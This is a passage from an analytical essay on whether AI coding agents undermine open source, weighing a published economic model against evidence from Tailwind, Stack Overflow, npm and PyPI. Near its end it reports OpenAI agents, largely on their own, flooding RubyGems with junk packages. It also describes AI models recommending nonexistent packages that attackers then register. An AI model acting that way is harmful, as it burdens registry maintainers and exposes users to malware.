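In the model, a 70 percent fall in the sharing cost offsets the 70 percent fall in the reward. Developers again share 100 packages, and user utility returns to its old level. But developers start only 150 projects, 30 percent of the old number. They share two thirds of them instead of a fifth, so the average package is a third worse than before AI, though the restored variety makes up for the lower quality. Even if sharing cost nothing and developers released everything they built, they would start only about 78 percent as many projects as before AI.

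Other maintainers think AI makes upkeep more work. Sam Saffron, who co-founded the forum software Discourse, argues in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* (2025) that AI has made code easy to generate but not to review. In the article that the forum thread quotes, cURL's maintainer, Stenberg, says that writing code the first time "was never the problem for any project". He considers AI much better at finding problems than at fixing them.

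If AI doubled the sharing cost, developers would share only 15 packages and user utility would fall to 49 percent of its old level. Entry would fall only from 26 to 24 percent, so a count of new projects would greatly understate the harm that higher upkeep costs do to users.

These accounts can be reconciled. Suppose that 100 proposals a year became 300 and their quality improved as umputun describes. The maintainer would receive 15 nonsense proposals instead of 30, but 120 to 135 that need more work instead of 60. Unless AI at least halved the time spent on each of the latter, the maintainer would be busier than before, though the project would be better. umputun concedes that in projects with thousands of contributors the nonsense alone could become a burden.

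Better security reports have a similar effect. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, as saying in spring 2026 that AI-generated reports had recently gone from obviously wrong to valid. Valid reports make software safer, but maintainers have to fix each vulnerability reported.

James Shore, whom Willison (2026) also quotes, argues that a programmer who doubles their output must halve the cost of maintaining each piece of it, or their total maintenance cost will rise. The same arithmetic applies in the model, where the same reward supports twice as many packages only if each costs half as much to share.

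The optimists' case is strongest when these savings are combined. If labor cost and the sharing cost both halved, entry would be 47 percent of its pre-AI level and variety 60 percent, but users would be within 2 percent of as well off as they were before AI. Neither reduction is far-fetched, and the result does not require maintainers to earn anything from AI-mediated users. Open source would still shrink considerably, as the paper's title suggests, but the loss to users claimed in the abstract would almost disappear.

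### More users

The number of users is constant in the model, although AI gives more people a reason to use open-source code. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. In it, 32 percent of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Organizations that build their own tools will often build them from open-source packages. The survey doesn't show how much spending the new tools displaced or whether they work reliably.

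AI may also draw people to open source by making the freedom to study and change code more useful. In *My comment on Devtools must be open source* (2026), Willison writes that even expert programmers could rarely spare the time to do this with the tools they use. Now he asks Claude several times a day to copy a project and explain how part of it works. In *Changing Devtools Is Cheap. Owning Them Isn't*, lalitm objects that keeping a changed copy takes continuing effort, which enthusiasts underestimate. Even so, open source has the advantage of letting users look inside a program, which closed software can't offer.

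Developers respond to the total reward, so more users can make up for a lower reward from each. If 30 percent of users still come directly, the number of users must grow by a factor of $0.3^{-0.9}$, or about three, to return entry to its old level. Variety would then be 89 percent of what it was, and the average user would be 44 percent better off than before AI. Restoring only user utility would take 1.8 times as many users.

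But the people AI brings in are the least likely to use the software directly. A clinic receptionist who can't program will not read Ana's documentation. If all the newcomers work through agents and contribute nothing, Ana still earns only from the original 300,000 direct users, and developers still share 30 packages, whether there are one million users or a hundred million.

These newcomers do no harm either, because code is nonrival, and they benefit from software they could not use before. The model's measure of user utility leaves out this benefit because it averages over a fixed population. If about 640,000 people who previously got nothing from packages began using them through agents, the total benefit to all users would be as large as before AI, even if the original users were 36 percent worse off on average.

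Some people who work through agents do contact maintainers. umputun estimates that about 90 percent of contributors now use AI to prepare what they submit, and that the number with useful ideas has at least doubled. Most want to fix a specific problem they have run into. A hobbyist maintainer would see them as engaged users, so it is too pessimistic to assume that they contribute nothing. But contributors are the most active users of any project, and Ben's colleague who gets a calendar from an agent may never contribute.

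The table compares the changes discussed so far, with each result shown as a multiple of its level before AI. In every row, AI-mediated users are assumed to contribute nothing.

| Change in addition to Theorem 3 | Entry | Variety | Average quality | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Labor cost falls by 84% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| Sharing cost falls by 70% | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
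| Sharing cost doubles | 0.24 | 0.15 | 1.16 | 0.49 |
| Labor and sharing costs both halve | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2.95 times as many users, 30% of them direct | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.04 | 1.44 |
| Newcomers who all work through AI | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.64 for original users |

### Code written afresh

In January 2026, Willison needed a program to read cron expressions, a compact notation for scheduling tasks. He would normally have looked for a library, but he hardly considered it before asking an agent to write the code and extensive tests. He worries more about falling demand for open source than about developers who stop publishing because AI companies train on their work.

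Nolan Lawson describes the same change as a maintainer. His blob-util, a small JavaScript library for handling binary data, is about ten years old and still has more than five million downloads a week. In *The fate of "small" open source* (2025), he writes that most developers would now happily have AI generate such code. This spares them another dependency whose performance is unknown and which an attacker could tamper with. Willison (2025) quotes Lawson's conclusion that the era of "small, low-value libraries" is over. Lawson adds, however, that browsers and other platforms were already absorbing what such libraries do.

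The developer Jeff Huntley goes further. In an essay discussed in Conffab's *what is the point of libraries*, he argues that if a task is common enough to need a trustworthy npm package, AI has seen enough examples of it to write the code itself. He would still not generate replacements for projects such as the video tool FFmpeg or the web framework React, where much of the value comes from how many other people use them.

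In the model, every user has to pick a package, so no one can use AI-written code instead. If that option is added, developers lose the reward from users who choose it, so they share fewer packages. But users also lose less when a package disappears, because they have an alternative.

If half of all users, direct and AI-mediated, have an agent write the code instead of using a package, developers share 15 packages rather than 30. This multiplies the value of the stock by $0.5^{1/\sigma}$. If people switch between packages and AI-written code as readily as between two packages, the extra option multiplies their utility by $0.5^{-1/\sigma}$. The two effects cancel exactly if developers can also use AI-written code in their own projects. Entry halves to about 65 projects, but users are no worse off than they were with 30 packages.

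The same holds whatever fraction of users leaves. User utility stays at 64 percent of its level before AI until AI-written code alone is worth more to users than everything the packages would offer. Beyond that point nobody uses packages, and each improvement in AI benefits users directly. Users would be as well off as before AI only if AI-written code alone were worth as much as the whole original stock of packages, which seems plausible for cron expressions but not for React.

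Everyone is better off if the only people who switch to AI-written code are those who would otherwise have used a package through an agent. Ana loses some of her downloads but no income, because those users brought her none, and they gain a better option. Maintainers lose out when someone like Willison switches, because he would otherwise have looked for a library and probably visited its website.

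AI-written code also lacks one of the main advantages of shared code. When Ben reports the leap-year error, Ana fixes it once for every clinic that uses her calendar. If ten thousand clinics each have an agent write a calendar, each clinic has to find and fix the leap-year error in its own. Agents may make those repairs easy, but somebody first has to notice that the appointments are wrong.

Koren argues that AI still needs new open source because one can't "just freeze the current state of OSS" and live off it. SlashGear's *Looks Like Vibe Coding Is Just As Problematic As Everyone Thought* quotes him telling 404 Media that if open source collapses, vibe coding "will go down with it". His argument is convincing for software that has to keep up with new devices, security holes and changes in other programs. It is weaker for small tasks that rarely change, since the old code and what AI models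 have learned from it would remain available even if nobody released another package. Huntley's exceptions also fit Koren's concession to The Register, quoted by PC Gamer, that "high-quality projects can still thrive". AI would then replace mostly small packages, which are the ones newcomers are most likely to start with.

### Rebuilding someone else's project

A competitor can also use AI to rebuild an entire project. In one week in February 2026, a single engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used AI to rebuild Next.js, a web framework that belongs to its rival Vercel. Cloudflare advertised that the result, vinext, prepares a website for release up to four times faster than Next.js. Developers call such a copy a "slop fork" (a fork is a separate version of someone else's project).

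Licenses offer little protection, because they cover a project's code and a rebuild copies only its behavior. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a package that detects how a text file is encoded, rewrote it with Claude and replaced its license with a more permissive one. The original author objected that the maintainer had not worked independently of the old code. An open-source lawyer saw no basis for keeping the old license, and no court has ruled on the matter.

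Some maintainers are looking for other defenses. jmmv, who long preferred permissive licenses, is considering the AGPL, which requires anyone who offers a modified version to share the changes. Maintainers could also keep a project's tests secret, since agents rely on them to check a rebuild, but jmmv finds this impractical and contrary to the spirit of free software. O'Nolan doubts that even closing the source would help for long, because he expects AI to rebuild closed products from what is publicly visible.

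Bleasel is less worried, since Next.js was always free to copy. He thinks its value lies in things other than the code, such as the community around it and the people who understand the problem. Anthropic bought Bun, a JavaScript tool with no revenue, although it could have copied the code for free. vinext also had serious security flaws at first. Vercel reported seven in the first week, and the security firm Hacktron found 24. vinext's agents still follow changes to Next.js every day, so it depends on the team whose work it copied, which supports Koren's point about freezing open source. But Bleasel accepts that a company is in danger if its product is just a cheaper, open version of an existing tool, because customers can get the same thing from a rebuild.

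In the model, rebuilds are a greater threat than their number would suggest. A developer has to build a project before learning whether it is any good, while someone who rebuilds it can wait and choose a proven success. In the example before AI, 69 successful projects make up for the losses on the other 431, and rebuilds take users from those 69. Faster coding lowers the cost of an attempt but may also lower the return on a successful one, and a calculation that changes only labor cost leaves out the second effect.

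### Limitations that the authors state

Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out teams. They say that larger teams soften the decline only marginally, but they give no calculation. Leaving out teams matters because much of the optimists' evidence concerns contributors. umputun's project gains from outsiders who fix problems for free, while the model has only a developer who does all the work and users who bring in a reward.

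The model also leaves out the enterprise sector, in which companies sell licenses or subscriptions to many clients. These companies can charge for access whether or not a client's staff read the documentation. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that large enterprises accounted for more than 69 percent of the open-source services market in 2022. If 69 percent of maintainers' reward did not depend on how people use packages, entry would fall by only 14 percent and users would be 31 percent better off than before AI. But the estimate describes who buys services, and maintainers may receive little of that money.

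Finally, all packages in the model are equally exposed to AI. Koren and colleagues expect that the difference between little-seen infrastructure and highly visible applications could create winners and losers even if users lose overall. At the preferred values, if visible packages kept a tenth of their direct users and infrastructure packages kept half, a visible package would have to be 2.9 times as good as an infrastructure package to be worth sharing at the same cost.

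## Whether engagement falls while use rises

The decline that Koren and colleagues predict depends on people continuing to use open-source packages as AI spreads while engaging less with the projects behind them. There is good evidence that people visit projects less often and ask fewer questions. The evidence that more people use packages is weaker, because it consists mostly of download counts, and machines account for many of the downloads.

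### Tailwind CSS

The best-known example is Tailwind CSS, a free package for styling web pages. Its creator, Adam Wathan, funded the work through Tailwind Labs, a company that sold ready-made page designs and components for a single payment of a few hundred dollars. According to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*, a programmer with a styling question would search Google, land on Tailwind's documentation, notice the paid products and perhaps buy one. AI assistants now answer such questions inside the code editor.

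In a January 2026 GitHub comment quoted by Willison (2026), Wathan wrote that Tailwind was growing faster than ever, but that traffic to its documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 percent. The company had just laid off three of its four engineers. In Tighten's podcast interview *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, Wathan says that Tailwind gets millions of downloads a day and yet "somehow we can't support eight people working on it full-time".

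The falling traffic also gave Wathan a reason not to make Tailwind easier to use through AI. A contributor had proposed publishing the documentation in a form that agents could easily read. Wathan thought this would help users but further reduce visits. He left the proposal unreviewed for about six months and then declined it. The model excludes this response because the relative productivity of agents is the same for every package and no maintainer can influence it.

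### Lost visits and lost sales

Lost visits account for only part of the fall in revenue. If each visit had still brought in as much as in early 2023, a 40 percent fall in visits would have cut the company's revenue by 40 percent. Revenue fell by about 80 percent, so each remaining visit brought in about a third as much as before. In Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, the host estimates that revenue fell by perhaps 70 percent, which would still mean that revenue per visit halved.

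The lost visits were probably also worth less than average, since someone who looks up the name of a style setting for the hundredth time has already seen the advertisement for the paid products many times. If so, they explain even less of the decline.

Wathan gives another reason in the Tighten interview: people now have AI tools create the page elements they would once have bought. This would hurt Tailwind Labs even if every user still read the documentation. The model leaves this out. It assumes that a direct user is always worth the same to a maintainer, so AI does harm only by turning direct users into AI-mediated ones. With 70 percent of users on agents, the paper's equations imply that if AI also halved what each direct user brings in, developers in the running example would share 15 packages instead of 30 and start about 54 projects instead of 129.

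Some of the decline may have nothing to do with AI. Wathan told Startups for the Rest of Us that revenue peaked in early 2023, about when nearly every web developer had heard of Tailwind, and that free competitors appeared later. The company also sold lifetime licenses, so it needed a steady supply of new customers. Joost, in *Tailwind paradox*, argues that sales under this pricing would have hit a limit even without AI, because only so many developers will ever pay $299 for page components. Installations can rise while such a company's sales fall, because old customers keep installing the package in new projects without paying again. Wathan calls AI a big part of the story but not "necessarily the whole story".

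The drop in documentation traffic is better evidence for the premise than the drop in revenue. A 40 percent fall while use grew rapidly is hard to explain unless people were getting answers elsewhere. Experienced users may look things up less often, but that would reduce traffic only a little.

### What has happened to Tailwind since

The layoffs attracted sponsors. PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* quotes the chief executive of the cloud company Vercel promising support on January 8, 2026. Firms that had ignored earlier requests also signed up, and sponsorship soon covered Tailwind's expenses without any product sales. Wathan was grateful but wary of running a business on what amounted to charity, which sponsors could easily cut from their budgets. Tailwind was also developing ui.sh, a new product it planned to sell by subscription.

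On September 9, 2026, the e-commerce company Shopify acquired Tailwind Labs. Nichols (2026) reports in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* that Shopify brought the team in-house. Wathan writes in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the package will stay free and the same people will maintain it. Existing customers keep access to the paid designs and ui.sh, but neither is open to new customers.

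Tailwind outlived the business that had paid for it. Shopify had its own reason to step in, since its online shops depend on the package. A package like Ana's calendar, which matters only a little to each of the many clinics that use it, is much less likely to find a buyer.

### Public questions

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public, lost activity soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs made an early causal estimate of ChatGPT's effect in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024). Stack Overflow was already shrinking, so to separate ChatGPT's effect from the existing decline, they compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese ones, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT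 then answered badly.

Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 percent relative to the comparison sites. The researchers regard this as a lower bound, since some people on those sites also used ChatGPT. Experienced users cut back about as much as newcomers, and readers' votes showed no change in the quality of the remaining posts. ChatGPT therefore replaced more than beginners' repetitive questions.

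The number of questions on the site has since fallen much further. Learner reports more than 100,000 a month just before ChatGPT and fewer than 1,500 in June 2026, a fall of at least 98.5 percent. Nobody has a comparison group for the whole period, so this figure, unlike the 25 percent, isn't a causal estimate. Part of the later fall was probably self-reinforcing, because the share of questions that get a response has halved from around 80 percent, which makes asking less worthwhile even for someone who would rather consult a person.

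Questions on Stack Overflow are only an indirect measure of what maintainers gain. Many are about programming languages in general, not packages, and users other than the maintainers answer most of the rest. If a stranger would have explained Ana's calendar to Ben, Ana loses little when Ben asks a chatbot instead, and she may even be glad that nobody expects her to answer. But she loses some publicity, because other programmers could have come across the exchange, and she may never see the complaint about leap years. Wachs told Learner that people still have conversations about programming, but now in private, and that OpenAI and Anthropic learn a lot from them.

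The decline began early, which causes a different problem for the model. In 2023 hardly anyone had a coding agent, so most people who took their questions to a chatbot were still direct users. Tailwind's traffic also began to fall in those years. Koren and colleagues assume that direct users remain as valuable to maintainers as before, but direct users were already visiting and asking less. Maintainers could therefore lose much of their users' engagement while the vibe-coding share is still low.

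Programming teachers have seen a similar loss. Josh Comeau, who teaches web development, told Learner that a course released in 2026 drew a third as many enrolments as earlier launches, and other teachers reported similar declines. Courses differ from packages, but some maintainers earn money by teaching the same audience how their own software works.

### Bug reports

Bug reports are closer to the engagement in the model, because users address them to the project itself. On GitHub, people report errors and request improvements in public entries called *issues*. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compares open-source projects before and after they adopted AI tools, and finds that issues became rarer and took substantially longer to resolve. Activity moved toward pull requests, and the number of participants rose modestly.

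This differs from the model, in which AI-mediated users stop contacting maintainers. Someone who would once have reported an error may now have an agent write the fix and submit that instead. The maintainer still hears from a person, and may like this more or less than before depending on the quality of the submissions. The study is a limited test of the premise because it covers projects whose own developers adopted AI, while the premise is about the people who use the package. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of a project's age, since a mature package may attract fewer reports anyway.

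### Which packages AI models favor

In the model, an agent picks whichever package its user would have picked. *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) examines how AI changes these choices. It compares two programming languages, Python and R. GitHub's autocomplete tool, Copilot, fully supported Python but not R, which is used mostly for statistics. In October 2021 GitHub opened Copilot to more code editors, and the number of people with access rose from under 5,000 to about 100,000 within a month.

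Batikas compared the Python and R versions of 1,351 packages over 36 months. This comparison cancels out anything that affected both versions of a package equally, such as new interest in a statistical method. The estimates measure the effect of Copilot's availability, whether or not a given programmer used it.

The table groups Python packages by how many other projects built on them beforehand and shows the effects on each group. People usually fork a project to study or change it.

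| Packages | Downloads | Forks | New projects building on the package, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.3% | +2.6% | no clear effect |
| Least built on | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Second quarter | +8.7% | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Third quarter | +29.0% | +2.8% | no clear effect |
| Most built on | +8.8% | +5.4% | +0.22 |

People downloaded many packages more often, but only the most established ones gained new dependent projects. Batikas measures the resulting concentration as a loss of "effective packages", the number of equally popular packages that would be as diverse as the real mix. Python lost about 28 of 961, or 3 percent. The same test with a false starting date a year earlier found no concentration, while a comparison of the languages Rust and Haskell did. Stars, forks and contributors did not become more concentrated.

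Copilot's suggestions seem to be responsible for the gains of established packages. When Batikas had models of Copilot's type complete real lines of code that load a package, they suggested packages from the most established quarter 2.33 times as often. The models also favored established packages in R, but packages benefited only in Python, where Copilot worked. The models' suggestions predicted a package's gains, but how often it appeared in the training data did not.

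Total engagement rose here, if forks count as engagement, but it rose less than use. The additional downloads brought about a quarter as many forks as they would have if forks had grown in proportion to downloads. As a measure of the vibe discount, that would be a loss of about three quarters. This is only a rough analogy, because forks are not income and a programmer who accepts an autocomplete suggestion is usually still a direct user.

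The size of the effect on downloads is also doubtful. Python has millions of programmers, so 100,000 people with Copilot would have had to change their behavior enormously to raise downloads by a tenth. Access grew further during the period, which makes the effect more plausible. But interest in machine learning was also growing, and most machine-learning work is done in Python, so this may explain some of the increase.

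Agents could have a stronger effect than autocomplete because they add packages to a program themselves instead of leaving the decision to a person. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) cites studies that put the adoption of coding agents on GitHub at close to 30 percent overall and 76 percent among new projects in early 2026.

In Theorem 3, AI-mediated users bring in no money, so maintainers earn the same whether agents send all of these users to one famous calendar package or spread them across fifty. Only the remaining direct users' choices determine which packages are worth sharing. If AI-mediated users did bring in money, established projects would receive more of it than the model implies, and it would be harder for an unknown package to cover the cost of sharing.

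### The experiment with six coding models

Koren's team has since tested the premise in experiments with six coding models. Learner reports that the team found large increases in downloads of packages the models frequently recommended, without the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. Koren asked, from a developer's perspective, "why should I write something that is only used by machines?"

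The January version of "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" does not include this experiment, and Learner's article of July 2026 appears to be the only public account of it. The article doesn't report the sample, effect sizes or measures of engagement, or explain how the researchers separated the effect of a recommendation from other causes.

The last omission matters most. Models tend to recommend packages that are already doing well, and such packages might have gained downloads anyway. Comparing often-recommended packages with rarely recommended ones therefore can't, alone, show whether the recommendations raised downloads. A comparison of similar packages before and after a new model began to recommend one of them more often would be more convincing.

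The gap between downloads and engagement is harder to attribute to popularity alone, since a package that becomes popular among people should also attract more questions and bug reports. If the result holds, it is the closest available match to the paper's premise. But a finding of no increase in engagement is hard to interpret without its margin of error. If downloads doubled and a 50 percent rise in bug reports were within that margin, the new users might still be contributing half as much as the old ones. Automatic downloads could also produce the whole pattern even if people's behavior hadn't changed.

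### What a download counts

A registry adds one to a package's download count whenever a computer fetches it, and this often happens automatically. Many teams have a server that rebuilds and tests the whole program each time someone saves a change, and it may fetch every package again. Suppose Ben saves 20 changes on each of 22 working days, and the server fetches Ana's calendar each time. Ben chose the calendar once, but it gains 440 downloads a month. If he then starts using AI and saves 2.8 times as many changes, which is the increase in commits that Demirer and colleagues measured, the monthly count rises to 1,232 with no new users.

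Wathan reports more than 110 million Tailwind installations a week, which exceeds common estimates of the number of professional programmers in the world, so the figure can't be read as a number of users. Malo and colleagues warn that downloads in one of their own comparisons include automatic updates. Download counts can also understate use, because some teams fetch each package from the registry once and then use a local copy.

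Even packages that nobody has a reason to want get downloaded. AI models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install it, which is called slopsquatting. Nesbitt's *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a timeline of open source's troubles, lists 128 such packages on npm that drew 121,539 downloads between July 2025 and January 2026, or about 950 each on average. Some of the downloads probably came from agents acting on the false recommendations, and others from security scanners that fetch any new package.

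Inflated counts could still help a maintainer if they attracted human attention. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), an experiment on whether signs of popularity lead people to download software, found little evidence of this. Treated packages did not receive detectably more stars, forks or issues on GitHub than the others. They had one more issue on average, with a margin of error from 1.4 fewer to 3.4 more, so a small benefit remains possible.

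The main risk in testing this premise is measuring engagement per download. If machines double the number of downloads, visits per download fall by half even if every person reads documentation and asks questions as much as before. That drop would look like a large vibe discount but wouldn't reflect any change in people's behavior. Counting the projects that list a package as a dependency is better, because a project that rebuilds itself a thousand times still counts once. But agents also let one person start many more projects, so even this count can grow faster than the number of users.

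### Measuring the vibe discount

The change in Tailwind visits per user depends on how many users there are, which is unknown. If the number of users has stayed the same since early 2023, visits per user have fallen by 40 percent. If it has doubled, they have fallen by 70 percent. Assuming that visits stand for the whole reward and that direct users visit as often as they did in early 2023, this fall equals the vibe discount times the share of users who work through agents. Dividing the fall by that share therefore gives the discount, which the table shows for two possible shares.

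| Users, compared with early 2023 | Fall in visits per user | Vibe discount if 70% use agents | Vibe discount if 90% use agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 40% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 times as many | 60% | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Twice as many | 70% | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Three times as many | 80% | impossible | 0.89 |

At a share of 70 percent, users in the model are no worse off than before AI as long as the discount is at most 0.65. The same drop in traffic therefore supports the paper's claim about harm to users if Tailwind has 50 percent more users than in 2023, and contradicts it if the number hasn't changed. In both cases the discount is far above the 0.16 at which developers would start as many projects as before. For the entry marked "impossible", traffic would have to fall by more than AI-mediated users once contributed, which would mean that direct users had also stopped visiting.

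A direct measurement must record how each person uses a package and what they then do for its project. Public data on GitHub would allow a first attempt. Agents often sign their work, so a researcher could sort projects by whether a person or an agent added Ana's calendar, then count how many of their owners reported a bug, asked a question or starred the calendar within six months. If 40 of 1,000 owners did so after adding it by hand and 10 of 1,000 did so after an agent added it, the discount on these forms of contact would be 0.75.

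That figure would be too high if people who rely on agents were never likely to contact maintainers. The vibe discount is the engagement lost when the same user switches to an agent, and a clinic receptionist who can't program would not have filed a bug report anyway. Comparing the same programmer's behavior across packages, some added by hand and some by an agent, would remove much of this bias. Unsigned agent work would still cause some AI-mediated users to be counted as direct users, which would make the discount look smaller.

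The companies that run agents could measure this better, because their records show which packages an agent installs and for how many customers. Such a company could have its agent choose at random between two equally suitable calendar packages. The maintainers could then compare visits, questions and sales to see what an additional AI-mediated user is worth. The agent could also mention the maintainer's paid products to a random half of its users, which would show whether part of the loss occurs only because users don't see those products advertised.

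Maintainers would have to supply the figures on money, and many don't collect even simpler ones. A contributor to the forum thread *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??* notes that the website of Django, a widely used package for building web applications, has no direct analytics. The contributor worries that fewer visits would make the project less attractive to sponsors, who pay partly to be seen. Sponsorship can therefore also depend on visits, even though users don't pay for it.

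## Whether the supply of projects and the work of maintaining them have changed

Theorems 2 and 3 make opposite predictions about how many projects developers start. If only developers use AI, they start more projects but share no more packages than before. If users also work through agents and contribute nothing, both numbers fall.

The table shows these predictions for the running example, with 70 percent of users on agents in Theorem 3 and an equal improvement in developers' tools in Theorem 2. The last three rows change one cost and leave out AI's other effects. The paper does not give any of these figures, but they all follow from its equations.

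| Case | Projects started | Packages shared | Share of projects released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Theorem 2 | 581 | 100 | 17% |
| Theorem 3 | 129 | 30 | 23% |
| Labor cost halves | 841 | 100 | 12% |
| Sharing cost halves | 545 | 200 | 37% |
| Sharing cost doubles | 459 | 50 | 11% |

No public data match these columns exactly. Registries count published packages, but publishing takes a minute, and the model's sharing cost includes years of upkeep. Many published packages would therefore not count as shared in the model.

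Registries also report new packages per month, whereas variety in the model is the number available at one time. Sustaining a stock of 100 packages takes ten new ones a year if each lasts ten years, but 100 a year if each lasts only one, so the number of new packages could rise tenfold without any increase in variety.

### New packages on npm and PyPI

The best evidence of a boom in packages that people use comes from Socket, which copies packages from the main registries and scans them for malicious code. In *AI Has Taken Over Open Source*, Staltz (2026) counted npm packages by month of creation, including only those with at least 100 downloads a week to leave out fake and dead packages. The count rose to about 3,000 a month by mid-2025 and passed 10,000 in 2026. A year earlier, Staltz had suspected that npm was past its peak.

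Including packages that failed the filter, developers published about 40,000 packages a month in late 2025 and about 100,000 by May 2026. So roughly 7.5 percent of new packages passed the filter before the boom and 10 percent during it. If the additional packages were mostly worthless, that share should have fallen.

The filter is easy to pass, though. If ten scanners and mirror sites each fetch every new version of a package, a developer whose agent publishes ten versions a week gets 100 weekly downloads without any users. Staltz concedes that the developers of some new packages may be gaming the count. The filter also seems to use current downloads, which would exclude older packages that once had users and make earlier months look weaker than they were.

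Socket has a commercial interest in these results. It sells automated scanning, which Staltz's article calls the "only viable solution" for staying secure, and a large influx of unfamiliar packages makes that advice more persuasive. An independent count would therefore be useful, and npm's public data would allow one.

To estimate how much AI contributed to the boom, Staltz looked for em dashes, which AI models use heavily, in each package's introductory text. The share of packages with one rose from 5 to 30 percent. If every AI-written introduction had an em dash, AI would have written about 26 percent of the introductions. If only half did, it would have written about 56 percent. These estimates cover only the introductions, and a package's code may have a different author.

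PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, shows a later and smaller increase. In March 2026, *So where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026) found no visible effect of AI on the number of new packages. The few spikes in recent years came from spam and malware. Gallagher and Dimmendaal updated the piece in April because new packages had passed 25,000 in March, nearly double the figure for March 2025.

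That is also about 2.3 times the monthly average for 2025, since PyPI (2025) reported just over 130,000 new projects that year. But monthly counts range from 8,000 to 24,000, according to PyPI's security engineer, quoted in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, so one busy month is weak evidence of a lasting change.

Raw counts can also rise without any increase in useful software. In May 2026, more than 2,000 junk packages appeared on RubyGems, the package registry for Ruby, and its maintainers froze new sign-ups for four days. Researchers traced the packages to a group of OpenAI agents operating largely on their own, according to The News International's *OpenAI agents flood RubyGems with 2,000 junk packages* (2026).

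### How much of the code AI writes

AI writes much of the code in some kinds of new projects, but few commits to the established projects that other software relies on show visible signs of it. *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, examined about 24,000 commits to 15 such projects from the first half of 2026. Fewer than 1 percent carried a marker naming an AI tool or agent. Two projects accounted for 73 percent of the marked commits, and almost half the projects had none.

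These figures are a lower limit because AI-written code may not carry a marker. The sample also favors projects in C, an old language common in infrastructure, and newer projects may use agents more. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) covers far more projects. Among those that had adopted agents, the share of commits with signs of AI authorship, excluding ordinary bots, rose from 1.6 percent in December 2025 to 6.7 percent in March 2026.

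The share is much higher among new MCP servers, which are small programs that connect AI agents to other software. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found signs of AI help in 6 percent of the servers created in January 2025 and 62 percent of those created in February 2026. People who build tools for agents are unusually likely to use agents themselves, so 62 percent is probably close to the upper end for new projects.

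The economics of maintenance depend more on who looks after the code later. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) finds that people make about 88 percent of the later commits that modify agent-written code. An earlier study that it cites found that most follow-up fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent. The results probably differ because the earlier study counted only verified fixes, not other upkeep. Some of people's commits may also contain unmarked AI work. Still, these figures give no reason to think that agents already maintain most of the code they write.

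By the end of 2025, AI had not visibly changed how often developers update older packages. Gallagher and Dimmendaal grouped the 15,000 most downloaded Python packages by year of creation and tracked their releases. Packages created after ChatGPT appeared had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with six for those created in 2014, but the increase had begun by 2019. Releases still became less frequent as packages aged, as they had before AI.

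The exception was popular packages about AI, which had 21 to 26 releases a year, while other popular packages had about ten. Developers of AI packages may be better at using AI, or investors enthusiastic about AI may be funding more work. The sample includes only packages that were popular in December 2025, so it can't show how many other packages developers abandoned.

### A set of projects that agents began

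ArtCraft is a set of open-source apps that imitate commercial programs such as Adobe's Photoshop. A small team started it in autumn 2026 and had agents write nearly all the initial code. Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch studied the first 13 apps in a December 2026 preprint, which Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) describes in detail.

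Within six weeks, the seven apps released first averaged about half a million lines of code and 300 commit authors. The researchers compared them with 70 of the most popular GitHub projects started between 2014 and 2020, which took about three years to reach 300 authors. Outside contributors soon did most of the work on ArtCraft, and many of them used agents too.

People working through agents came to these projects in large numbers, which counts against a strict reading of the paper's premise. But most of them came after news coverage in October. Activity from outsiders tripled within four days, to about 1,500 commits and pull requests a day, and then slowly declined. An ordinary calendar package is unlikely to get that kind of publicity. The preprint also does not report how many of the proposed changes the team accepted.

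Between 30 and 40 percent of commits and pull requests were bug fixes, up to twice the share in the comparison projects when those projects began. Sobania and Briesch take this as a sign that agent-written code needs more repair. If they are right, agents shift some of the work on a project from building it to maintaining it. In the model, a lower labor cost would then come with a higher sharing cost, and the number of maintained packages would fall even as developers started more projects.

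According to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026), the developer first projected that the apps would match Adobe's within about a month, then said they were "not anywhere close to ready". The project's roadmap listed the work as 45 percent ready for real use. A registry or a count of repositories would still include each app as a new project from its first day.

ArtCraft had a large advantage over most new projects because Adobe had already decided what its apps should do. Malo and colleagues found 575 potential open-source alternatives to selected commercial products, so imitation may account for a fair amount of the new supply. They have not confirmed that all 575 do the same job as the originals.

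### Maintainers' workload

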